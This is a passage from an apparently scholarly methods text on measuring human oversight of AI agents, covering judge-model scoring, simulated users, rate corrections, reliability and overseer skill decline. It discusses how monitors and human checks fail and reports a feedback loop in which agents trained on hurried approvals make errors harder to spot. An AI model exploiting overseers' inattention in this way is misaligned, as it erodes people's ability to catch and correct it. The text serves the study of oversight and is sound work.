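An operating log can record that an AI agent handling refunds stopped to ask its operator a question, but not whether the question was worth asking. A judge model can read the whole conversation and grade it. Anthropic, for example, had Claude rate agent actions for risk and autonomy. Many studies also replace the person in the conversation with a simulated user, a second model that follows written instructions to play a customer or an operator.

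Scores given by a language model may describe either the AI's behaviour or the person's actual control, and the two can differ. Suppose an AI agent that handles refunds explains every large refund and waits for approval. A judge model would rate this behaviour highly even if the operator approves everything by reflex. Conversely, a pushy assistant may score badly even though it has little influence on an expert who ignores it. These differences are hard to detect from a transcript, which contains everything the assistant wrote but only what the person chose to type.

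### HumanAgencyBench

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their actions. They scored 25 AI models on six behaviours that they expect to support it:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for advice but leaves out an essential fact | 24.2% |
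| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as buying only hexagonal furniture, and asks what to choose | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Sends a paragraph with one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Begs the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer, but not the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Treats the assistant as a friend, mentor or adviser | 33.0% |

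For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate tests from the researchers' instructions and examples, then rated them. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them by similarity and took the most central test from each group, which left 500 varied tests. Each AI model being tested answered all 500, and a judge model, OpenAI's o3, checked every answer against a list of faults. An answer starts with ten points and loses some for each fault, down to zero. The model's score for that behaviour is its average over the 500 answers, as a percentage.

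In one test, a user asks why a statistic called adjusted R-squared keeps falling but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied with a question and a small experiment to try, and kept all ten points. Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero because its deductions totalled 18 points: 7 for giving the solution, 5 for leaving the user nothing to work out, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for suggesting no further steps.

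What a percentage means depends on the deductions. An assistant loses 7 points for ignoring the false statement in a misinformation test, so one that never corrects anything can score 30%, while one that never asks a clarifying question scores 0%. The averages for these two behaviours, 39.6% and 24.2%, are therefore on different scales, and any overall average across the six behaviours combines different scales.

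The tests for clarifying questions also resemble a detection test with no correct outputs. Each test omits an essential fact, so an assistant could ask a question before every reply and never be wrong to ask. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some experienced users would rather have a best guess than a question.

### Agreement between raters

To check the scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that works for any number of raters. It is unrelated to Cronbach's alpha for questionnaires. The formula is

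α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters agree perfectly and about 0 if they agree only as much as they would by chance. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually measured as the average squared difference. Suppose two judges score three answers, giving the first 10 and 8, the second 4 and 4, and the third 0 and 2. The average squared difference is 2.67 between scores for the same answer and 27.7 across all pairs of the six scores. Alpha is then 1 − 2.67/27.7 = .90.

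| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| o3 with three wordings of the rubric's introduction | .911 |
| o3 with the deductions in three different orders | .896 |
| Pairs of different judge models | .718 to .797 |
| o3 and the average human rating | .583 |
| One person and the average of the others | .320 |

The human ratings came from 468 online workers, who rated 900 answers about five times each.

The first two results show that o3's scores hardly depend on small changes to its instructions. The third shows that different models apply the rubric fairly similarly, though agreement varies by behaviour. Agreement between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was .927 for deferring decisions but only .627 for encouraging learning. Judges agreed more closely on how the assistants ranked, with rank correlations of at least .914 between o3 and each of three other judges. This makes it less likely that o3 favoured its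 own answers when it scored them. But models trained on similar text may share mistakes.

The judge, o3, agreed with the average human rating better than individual people did, which Sturgeon and colleagues take as support for using it. Even a perfect judge would score well below 1 here, since an average of five noisy ratings is still noisy. The low agreement between people is more worrying. Better raters would help if the workers were hurried or knew too little about the topics, but not if the problem is that the rubric leaves too much open to interpretation. The researchers inspected disagreements between o3 and the workers and tended to side with o3. Since they also wrote the rubric, this mostly suggests that o3 applies it as they intended.

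These figures don't measure whether users gain or lose agency, because they all compare ratings of the same text. A student who receives only guiding questions might learn more, or might give up and ask another chatbot, and raters could agree perfectly in both cases that the assistant withheld the answer. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency, a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

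The scores also depend on the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Sturgeon and colleagues tested nine newer models on 600 of the tests with different system prompts. Models scored 6.5 to 21.1 percentage points higher when instructed to support the user's autonomy than when instructed to follow requests directly and efficiently. For deferring important decisions, the average gap was 30.1 points. Two Claude models took the top two places under every prompt, so some comparisons between models hold across prompts. But a company that builds a product on one of these models should test the model with the product's own system prompt instead of quoting the published percentage.

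### How simulated users differ from people

The simulated users in HumanAgencyBench send only one message. In longer tests, simulated users must react to what the AI does, so the results depend on how realistic those reactions are.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and tended to supply all their information at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tried something else without objecting, while people were more likely to object. The agent also succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. The simulated users rated the agent too highly. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the agent's overall performance by 18% of the scale.

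Simulated users' lack of pushback matters most for research on oversight, because objecting to errors is a large part of an overseer's job. Zhou and colleagues include reactions to errors in an index of realism from 0 to 100, on which the best simulator scored 76.0 and people, compared with each other, scored 92.7. But the index compares how often certain behaviours occur overall, so a simulated user that objected as often as people do, but to the agent's correct actions, could still get full marks for reactions to errors. The people in the study were paid to play customers, and customers with their own money at stake might push back more.

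An agent's success rate can also depend on which model simulates the user, and it varied by up to 9 percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Simulated users substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Tests of simulators can also miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user altered to give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of four test suites for simulators detected the alteration.

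### Human checks in HAS-Bench

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much agents benefit from human participation, using 397 tasks in areas such as retail, coding and negotiation. In one condition, the agent works alone. In another, called equal partnership, GPT-4.1 plays a person who can answer the agent's questions, comment on its drafts and authorise its actions. GPT-4.1 also judges whatever a program can't check, such as whether the agent's questions were necessary. Across five agents, partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

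This figure is weak evidence of the value of human involvement in ordinary work. No people took part in the tasks, and the instructions for selecting tasks excluded any that an agent could complete identically without a person. That exclusion is sensible for a test of collaboration, but it means some of the measured benefit comes from how the tasks were chosen.

Four human reviewers rated 79 of the benchmark's scenarios, with three reviewers for each. The average quality score was 18.1 out of 20, and 91.1% of the scenarios passed. These ratings are good evidence that most scenarios are realistic and workable, but not that GPT-4.1 behaves like a person or judges accurately. Wu and colleagues describe a plan for people to check 600 of the model's judgements, but they report no results.

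They also had four models play the person on 60 of the tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 15.0% without a simulated person and between 26.7% and 40.0% with one, depending on which model played the person. All four models may be more cooperative than people, as Zhou and colleagues found for simulated users in general. GPT-4.1 was the judge throughout.

One of the benchmark's safety measures counts the tasks in which the agent took no protected action, such as changing a booking, without approval. This doesn't need a judge model and is easy to verify from the record, but a simulated person who approved everything would produce a perfect score. To measure control, the test would also need to include requests that the person should refuse, and count how many they did refuse.

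### Labels for real conversations

Judge models can also grade conversations with real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to look for signs of disempowerment in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A smaller Claude model first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: whether the AI could distort the user's beliefs, whether the user was handing over moral judgements, and whether they were handing over decisions that depend on their values. Severe ratings were most common for distorted beliefs, at 0.076% of all conversations.

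These ratings describe the potential for disempowerment, which may not be realized. For example, someone who asks an AI to write a difficult message to their partner may know exactly what they want to say. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending the message. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They think these figures are probably too low, because many people never return to report regret.

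To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on the three scales and on four related ones, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Claude's rating matched the label exactly in 74% of the 350 cases and was within one level in 96%. Coming within one level is easy when there are only four, since a classifier that always answered "mild" would do so for every label except "severe". Labels from one person also can't show how much people would disagree with each other.

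The labelled conversations came from users who had rated a response with a thumbs up or down, and Sharma and colleagues deliberately added severe cases. This sample is a reasonable way to check whether Claude understands the scales, but it can't show how often Claude raises a false alarm in ordinary conversations, which is the most important question for a rate as low as 0.076%. The researchers warn that their results aren't precise estimates. For actual disempowerment, they checked the classifiers on only a handful of examples. They argue correctly that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations, but even one false alarm in 10,000 conversations would account for more than half of the 0.018%.

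### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

For a judge model, sensitivity means the hit rate (not d′, as in detection tests), and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. Like an override rate, the observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to judge models:

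true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of .90 and a specificity of .98 flags 3% of the refund agent's conversations for pressuring the operator. The true rate is (.03 + .98 − 1) / (.90 + .98 − 1) = .01/.88, or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 conversations, the judge flags 300, but only about 102 of those flags are correct. The other 198 are false alarms from the much larger number of harmless conversations.

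The result depends heavily on specificity. The true rate would be 2.2% if specificity were .99 and zero if it were .97. Suppose the company estimated specificity by having experts label 200 harmless conversations, of which the judge wrongly flagged 4. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about .950 to .995, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%, even if the company knew the sensitivity exactly. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

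For the 0.076% rate of severe belief distortion, labelling random harmless conversations would be very slow. Even with no false alarms among 4,000 of them, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.075%, enough to explain almost the whole figure. It would be more efficient to audit two random samples, as with override logs: some of the roughly 1,140 flagged conversations, with the users' consent, and some unflagged ones. The first gives the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, and the second helps estimate its sensitivity. Then

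true rate = observed rate × precision / sensitivity

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) shows how large this correction can be. A language model sorted conversations into asking, doing and expressing, and one of the researchers labelled 194 of them without seeing the model's labels. For expressing, sensitivity was .78 but precision only .35. If the labelled sample is representative, the true share of expressing conversations is about 45% of the model's figure (.35/.78). The paper treats the model's figure as a noisy upper bound.

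A company that compares several AI models should also label conversations from each one, so that it can estimate the judge's error rates separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one estimate for every model assumes the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. Suppose two refund agents each pressure operators in 1% of conversations, but the second has a blunter style that the judge sometimes mistakes for pressure. The judge's specificity is .98 for the first agent and .96 for the second, and its sensitivity is .90 for both. It flags 2.9% of the first agent's conversations and 4.9% of the second's. If the company corrects both figures with the first agent's specificity, it gets 1.0% and about 3.3%, so the second agent wrongly appears to pressure operators more than three times as often as the first.

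### What would count as validation

The evidence needed to validate a judge model's scores depends on the claim they support. For a claim about the AI's behaviour, expert labels may be enough. The experts should know the subject, such as teachers if the judge scores whether an AI encourages learning, and should work independently without seeing the judge's scores. They should label both flagged and ordinary conversations, with enough of each to estimate the rates of false positives and false negatives.

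A claim that people stay in charge also needs evidence from outcomes for real users. HumanAgencyBench (Sturgeon et al.) suggests randomized trials in education. Students could work with an assistant that scores high or low on encouraging learning, then take a test a week later without any assistant. The refund company could randomly assign its operators to two versions of the agent, with the same errors seeded in both, where the judge rates one version much higher for leaving people in charge. If operators stop no more errors with the higher-rated version, the score may still describe the agent's manner, but the company shouldn't report it as a measure of human control.

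The company should repeat the check with expert labels whenever the judge model changes, including when its provider updates it under the same name. If a new judge had the same sensitivity as the old one but a specificity of .97 instead of .98, the share of flagged conversations would rise from 3% to 4% at a true rate of 1.1%, even though neither the agent nor the operators had changed. The company could detect this jump by scoring last month's conversations with both judges, but it would need the expert labels to find out which judge is more accurate.

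## How precise a score is and how far it transfers

Anyone who acts on an oversight score assumes that it would be about the same on another day, with other cases, other overseers or the next version of the AI. Each assumption can fail while the others hold. For instance, an operator's hit rate might be stable from week to week but apply to only one kind of error. Researchers can use a pilot study to estimate how much each of these factors changes the score, then plan a test long enough for the decision it has to support.

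### Separating the sources of error

Classical test theory combines all the error in a score into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the error by source, such as cases, days and raters.

Suppose the refund company has 60 randomly chosen operators rule on the same 40 seeded errors. Each operator scores 1 for catching an error and 0 for missing it, and the average hit rate is 72%. Because every operator sees every case, the design is called crossed, and each score has four parts:

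score = overall average + operator's effect + case's effect + remainder

The remainder covers chance and any difficulty a particular operator may have with a particular case. Suppose its variance is 0.12. The 60 operators' hit rates have a variance of 0.023, of which the remainders contribute 0.12/40 = 0.003 and real differences between operators contribute the other 0.02. The 40 cases' catch rates have a variance of 0.062, of which the remainders contribute 0.12/60 = 0.002 and real differences in difficulty contribute the other 0.06.

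| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 0.02 | Some operators catch more errors than others |
| Cases | 0.06 | Some errors are harder for everyone |
| Remainder | 0.12 | Some operators struggle with particular cases, and luck plays a part |

The company can now predict the reliability of a test with any number of cases n. If it only wants to rank operators who all get the same cases, difficulty affects everyone equally and drops out:

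coefficient for ranking = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.12/n)

This gives .40 for 4 cases and .80 for 24. If the company instead lets anyone with a hit rate above 80% work without a second reviewer, difficulty matters, because an easy set of cases would lift more people over the line. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language-model ratings, recommends a different coefficient for such cut-offs:

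coefficient for a cut-off = 0.02 / (0.02 + (0.06 + 0.12)/n)

The reliability of a 24-case test is only .73, and reaching .80 takes 36 cases. An individual score is also less precise than that coefficient might suggest. With 24 cases, its error has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so an operator whose long-run hit rate is 72% could easily score from 55% to 89%.

The large remainder in this example is realistic. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, research on performance tests in education has found that doing well on one task only weakly predicts doing well on another, so a dependable score requires many tasks.

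The company can also use these figures to estimate how precisely it knows the average hit rate of its whole workforce. Treating the 2,400 rulings as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. That is far too narrow, because the rulings concern only 40 errors, which may be easier or harder to catch than the agent's errors in general. Allowing for this widens the margin to about 8.5 points, and testing 6,000 operators on the same 40 errors would reduce it only to about 7.6. Similarly, the two-point margin around the 13.6% in Anthropic's study of dangerous commands allows only for the choice of testers, and would be too narrow if the testers saw just a few different commands.

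#### Days, raters and the AI's own randomness

A one-day pilot can't distinguish a good operator from one having a good day. Suppose a second pilot, spread over several days, shows that half of the 0.02 variance between operators was due to the day. The lasting differences between operators then have a variance of 0.01, and a 24-case test on a single day has a coefficient of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005) = .40 instead of .80. Adding cases on the same day could not raise it above .50, but splitting the same 24 cases over four days would raise it to .57.

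*A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* also concludes that measuring a stable trait may take more than one session. In the study, more than 250 people completed a set of cognitive tasks over several days.

Raters are another source of error if people or a judge model grade the responses. A live AI agent is one more, because it can behave differently given the same input, and each operator sees only one run. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* suggests replaying the same input many times to estimate how much error this adds.

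The theory also applies when researchers score an AI model instead of a person. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) examines how much a model's ranking of outcomes changes with the test used. It computes a ratio that approaches 1 when the ranking depends on the particular pairing of model and test. Researchers could run the same check on a benchmark of how well assistants support human control before describing its scores as properties of the models.

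### How much longer a test has to be

Testers who know only a test's overall reliability can use the Spearman–Brown formula. If ρ is the current reliability and the test becomes k times as long, the new reliability is

ρₖ = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k gives the length needed to reach a target reliability ρ*:

k = ρ*(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − ρ*)]

A test with a reliability of .40 must be (0.80 × 0.60) / (0.40 × 0.20) = 6 times as long to reach .80, which matches the increase from 4 cases to 24. Going from .80 to .90 then takes 2.25 times as many cases, for a total of 54.

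The formula assumes that the added cases are as informative as the old ones and independent of them. Ten seeded errors in one customer's file violate this assumption, because an operator who misunderstands the file may miss all ten. Counting them as one long case is safer. Adding cases also can't remove an error that is the same for every case, such as the effect of an operator's bad day.

Cases that people can get right without the skill being measured add little information. This matters if operators are allowed to use a second AI to check the agent's work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines a case's "AI floor" as the success rate of the best strategy that takes almost no effort or skill, such as passing on an AI's answer unchanged. For people whose ability matches the case's difficulty, a case with floor c gives (1 − c)/(1 + c) of the information it would give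 with no floor. If the second AI alone catches half of the seeded errors, the company needs three times as many cases to measure its operators as precisely.

### Strong effects, poor rankings

A task that produces the same result in every experiment can still be almost useless for comparing individuals. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested students on seven well-known tasks twice, three weeks apart. In the flanker task, people report the direction of an arrow, and they respond more slowly when the arrows around it point the other way. This slowing is easy to reproduce, but the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely people's scores on the two occasions agree, was only .40 in one group and .57 in another. For the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, it was .60 and .66. In another task, people recognised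 a large letter faster than the small letters that formed it. This effect was highly robust, but its estimated reliability was zero.

The explanation lies in what researchers do with differences between people. An experimenter wants everyone to respond alike, because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect. Someone who ranks individuals needs that variation. As with the thermometer used on healthy staff, reliability is low when people hardly differ, however carefully researchers measure them. Many experimental scores are also differences between two conditions, and subtracting removes much of what distinguishes people while keeping the error from both. For two scores with equal variance and equal reliability r that correlate at c,

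reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose operators' hit rates with and without an explanation each have a reliability of .80 and correlate at .70. The difference between the two rates, which measures how much each operator benefits from the explanation, then has a reliability of .33. A company might therefore have strong evidence that explanations help its operators on average but be unable to tell reliably which operators they help most.

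*Clarifying the reliability paradox* points out that low reliability can harm comparisons between groups as well as rankings of individuals, though some studies treat it as a problem only for rankings. Measurement error widens the spread of scores within each group, so a difference between groups looks smaller relative to that spread. With a reliability of .40, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations shrinks to about 0.5, and researchers need about 2.5 times as many people to detect it as they would without measurement error.

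Better task design can make individual scores more reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that adding a feature that made people process the conflicting information produced reliable scores in under 100 trials per task.

#### Is reliance stable from one week to the next?

Nobody appears to have published a test-retest coefficient for RAIR or RSR with an AI adviser. The closest evidence comes from a study with a human adviser, *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility* (Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues, 2024), in which 39 people completed the same task twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 trials, participants bet on one of two colours after seeing the odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Test-retest reliability was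 below .50 for how often they followed the advice and reached .61 for the accuracy of their choices.

Participants followed the advice more often the second time, without becoming more accurate. This rise explains little of the low reliability, because a shift that affects everyone similarly doesn't change how they rank. Karvelis and colleagues suspect that changes in mood, motivation or energy lowered the reliability, but they didn't measure these. They also suggest that some people feared a trick in the first session, so comparing the second and third sessions might show more stability. The estimates are rough because they come from 39 people. Behaviour could be more or less stable with an AI adviser that has no apparent motives.

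Some evidence suggests that people's reliance on AI advice is consistent within a session. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave people logic puzzles about prescribing medicine to aliens. In experiments with 159 and 316 participants, people's over-reliance on the AI in the first half predicted their over-reliance in the second. The researchers take this as evidence of an underlying trait. It could equally reflect a habit that people adopted in the first few minutes and would have dropped by the following week, so researchers need a second, later session to support a claim about a trait.

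Such a study doesn't have to be large. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports retests of its questionnaire after one week with 92 people and after two weeks with 122. According to the paper's sample-size calculation, a reasonably precise estimate required at least 90. A similar study of RAIR and RSR would need many more decisions per person than most experiments collect, because both scores use only a small share of each person's decisions.

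### When nobody misses anything

A perfect result on a short test is weak evidence that failures are rare. If overseers miss a share m of errors, the chance that they catch all n seeded errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 60 errors and no misses, the limit is 4.9%. If the agent makes 1,000 harmful errors a year, a perfect score on this test is therefore compatible with about 49 getting through. A single miss in 60 would raise the limit to 7.7%. Turning the formula around gives the number of errors that overseers must catch without a miss:

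| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded errors needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 60 operators each see one seeded error a day, the company can collect 300 results in a five-day week. Catching all 300 would support a claim about the operators' average but not about any one operator, because each would have handled only five. To support a claim that one operator misses fewer than 5% of errors, that operator would have to catch 59 in a row.

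The limit is also valid only if the errors are independent and typical of the agent's real ones. If the 60 errors are ten situations with six variants each, and results for variants of the same situation correlate at .50, a standard correction gives an effective sample of about 60 / (1 + 5 × 0.50) = 17 independent errors. The limit then rises to roughly 16%. Testing more variants of one forged receipt also would not show how often operators miss a refund that the agent forgot to issue.

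### When equal scores mean different things

The same answer may also mean different things in two groups, which makes their scores hard to compare. Suppose the refund company has its operators in Leeds and Cork rate four statements about felt control from 1 to 7. Cork operators sign a form every morning that makes them responsible for the agent's refunds, so they rate "I am in charge of the agent" 0.8 points higher than Leeds operators who feel equally in control. This raises Cork's average over the four statements by 0.2 points, and a manager might wrongly credit its training programme.

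Measurement invariance means that the scale works the same way in both groups. Researchers test it with a factor model in which

answer = intercept + loading × attribute + error

The intercept is the answer expected from someone at the zero point of the attribute, which is usually set at one group's average. In Cork, the first statement has a higher intercept. Researchers fit a series of models, each requiring more parameters to be equal across groups, and check whether the fit gets clearly worse. They commonly accept a stricter model if CFI falls by no more than .01 and RMSEA rises by no more than .015 from the previous model.

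| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can't compare if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Anything, because the scores describe different attributes |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the attribute relates to other things, or average scores |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores |

*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports invariance tests for a questionnaire on five types of reliance. It compared men with women, students whose parents had been to university with those whose parents hadn't, and science students with those in other subjects. CFI never fell by more than .002 and RMSEA never rose, so the results passed all three levels. However, the basic model had a CFI of only about .90 in each comparison, below the usual cut-off of .95. A model can pass an invariance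 test even if it fits both groups poorly, because the test only checks whether it fits them equally well. The study gives reasonable support for comparing these groups' averages, but the division into five types needs more work.

Comparing scores between countries is harder. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* found that the structure and loadings of a trust scale held across nationalities, but some intercepts differed. A difference between two countries' raw averages would therefore partly reflect how people in each country answer particular items. The researchers let those intercepts vary in the model, which is sensible if the intercepts of enough other items are equal. A company without the data for such a model could drop the problem items in both countries and see whether its conclusion changes.

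Even the number of factors may differ between situations. In *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale*, Cui, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) ended up with 14 items in two dimensions for people who hadn't used a product, and 11 items in three dimensions for people who had. If experience changes the structure of trust, subtracting a "before" score from an "after" score makes no sense. The study can't show whether experience has this effect, because the products also differed. One phase compared people who hadn't used automated driving with people who had used satellite navigation on their phones. Following the same people as they learn to use one product would be a better test.

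Researchers often suggest uses for a scale that its invariance tests don't support. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, report invariance between men and women among 752 British users of language models. They also suggest that organisations could use the scale to monitor shifts in trust, but that would require evidence of invariance over time.

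*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent AI use, describes a scale of reliance behaviours that Hou and colleagues also checked on 1,173 responses from a second problem-solving activity. This is good evidence that the scale's structure isn't tied to a single task. Comparing average scores between the two activities would also require equal loadings and intercepts.

#### The same problem in behavioural scores

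Scores computed from decisions have no intercepts, but they too can mean different things in different groups. In 2012 Hugo Mercier and colleagues found that Japanese students followed advice more than French students did. Schultze and Chen (2025) point out in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* that some of the questions were about Western culture, such as the completion date of the Empire State Building. The Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate. People follow advice more when a task is hard for them, so the difference in advice taking may have come from knowledge rather than culture.

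Schultze and Chen built a task that depends less on where people grew up. Participants estimate a value from several imprecise measurements, and an adviser sees other measurements of the same value. When both see the same number of measurements, the best policy is to give the advice a weight of 50%. Chinese participants still took more advice than German ones, mainly because they averaged the two estimates more often, and this brought them closer to the best policy. A company that compares reliance between offices could at least check that unaided operators in both find the cases equally difficult.

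### From a test to everyday work

Many reliance studies test novices, and their averages and reliabilities may not hold for professionals. If the variance in professionals' true hit rates were a quarter of that in the refund pilot, the 24-case test's reliability would fall from .80 to .50 with the same cases. Experts may also lose their advantage in unfamiliar work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in a new programming language. It is safest to run the pilot with the people who will do the job, on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cases they will see.

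Short tests can misrepresent long shifts because people adapt their effort to the situation. Participants interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described checking an agent less when little was at stake, when the task didn't interest them, or when they were short of time and concentrated on finishing. A detection test taken in a quiet room, with a manager interested in the result, changes all of these conditions.

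Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure can also affect behaviour after it ends. In their first experiment, participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with a timer in every other block. People changed their behaviour when the timer first appeared, then largely kept the new behaviour after it disappeared. In the second experiment, separate groups worked for 20 minutes with or without time pressure. Those under pressure over-relied more when the advice appeared before they had given an answer than when it appeared afterwards, while those without pressure showed no such difference. An operator's score may therefore depend on whether the test comes before or after a busy period. Spreading seeded errors across whole shifts avoids having to guess which hour is typical.

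Few studies last long enough to show what happens over months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that most research on oversight consists of short laboratory studies outside people's normal jobs. The paper's own study ran for three months with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for 159 statistics students. Eight people are too few to estimate a score's reliability, but a study like this can reveal changes in the work that a one-hour test would miss.

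#### Do overseers get worse at overseeing?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Catching an agent's errors takes knowledge of the task, sustained attention and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. People maintain these abilities by doing the work that the agent takes over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983. As a system improves, its operators get less practice for the rare moments when they have to step in.

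Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that starts when tired overseers approve outputs that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers train the agent on those approvals, it will produce more such outputs, and its errors will become harder to spot. Hit rates could then fall even among operators whose skills haven't changed.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. A search engine leaves the user to act on its results, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as it works, and agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. This argument makes decline plausible but doesn't establish how quickly it happens. Much of the evidence in their paper comes from people's own reports, essay writing and older forms of automation. To measure the rate for a particular job, a company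 would have to test the same overseers repeatedly, ideally with a randomly chosen half regularly doing some of the work without the agent.

Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors and using missed ones to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adjust their work to score well. The trigger must also allow for chance. An alert operator with a hit rate of 80% misses one planted error in five on average, so acting on every miss would often send good operators for retraining. A rule that flags operators only when they miss at least three of five planted errors would wrongly flag this operator about 6% of the time, but it would flag an operator whose hit rate has dropped to 50% only half the time.

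### When a score should expire

If performance declines, a score should lose its force once it no longer supports the decision it was meant for. Suppose the refund company requires an average hit rate of at least 60%. It has measured 72%, and allowing for error at 95% confidence means subtracting about 7 points. If hit rates fall by 0.7 points a month, then

months until expiry = (measured rate − allowance for error − required rate) / monthly decline = (72 − 7.1 − 60) / 0.7 = 7

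A test with half the error would stay valid for 12 months, so a more precise test also needs repeating less often. The formula assumes a steady decline. If the company doesn't know the rate of decline, it could retest after three months and use the results to set the next interval.

To estimate the decline, the company should give the same operators the same cases again, provided they don't remember them. If the cases were new each time, differences in their difficulty would give the change in the average score a standard error of almost 6 points in the pilot's design, enough to hide several months of decline. Reusing the cases would cut the standard error to about 1 point, not counting any day-to-day changes that affect the whole team.

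Some changes should make a score expire at once, whatever the date. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats a change of AI model as a new version of the test, because cases that were hard for the old model may be easy for the new one, or the reverse. In an oversight test, a new agent may make errors that operators have never seen. A redesigned approval screen, a new type of customer or the replacement of much of the team should also make a score expire.

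Retesting everyone after every small update would be impractical, so the company could first replay several hundred stored refund requests through the old and new agents and have experts compare the errors. It can keep the score if the number and kinds of error are much the same; otherwise, it should retest with new errors plus some of the old ones as anchors. If the overall hit rate falls from 72% to 60% but operators still catch 75% of the anchors, as before, the new agent's errors are probably harder to spot. If the hit rate on the anchors has dropped too, the operators have probably changed.

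The result of a slow test can soon be out of date. At one seeded error per working day, a 30-error test takes six weeks. If the agent's provider makes a major update every two months, the result applies to the current agent for only about two and a half weeks. The company would do better to seed errors continuously and run a short test with more frequent errors after each major update. Until the new results are in, it can still publish the old score with its dates and the agent's version, but it shouldn't use that score to let anyone work without a second reviewer.

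## Checking a measure against other measures and real outcomes

A score can be precise, stable and up to date and still measure the wrong attribute. To check for this, researchers compare it with other measures and with outcomes that matter in their own right.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Two questionnaires can correlate because they measure the same attribute, or only because some people tick high numbers on any questionnaire. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed separating these explanations by measuring at least two attributes, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

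Suppose the refund company does this for felt control and oversight quality. Operators rate both in a questionnaire. In a task, they bet small sums on whether their next stop command will take effect, which indicates how much control they think they have. In another task, the company seeds errors and scores how much harm each operator prevents, minus the harm from blocking correct refunds. These invented results would be encouraging:

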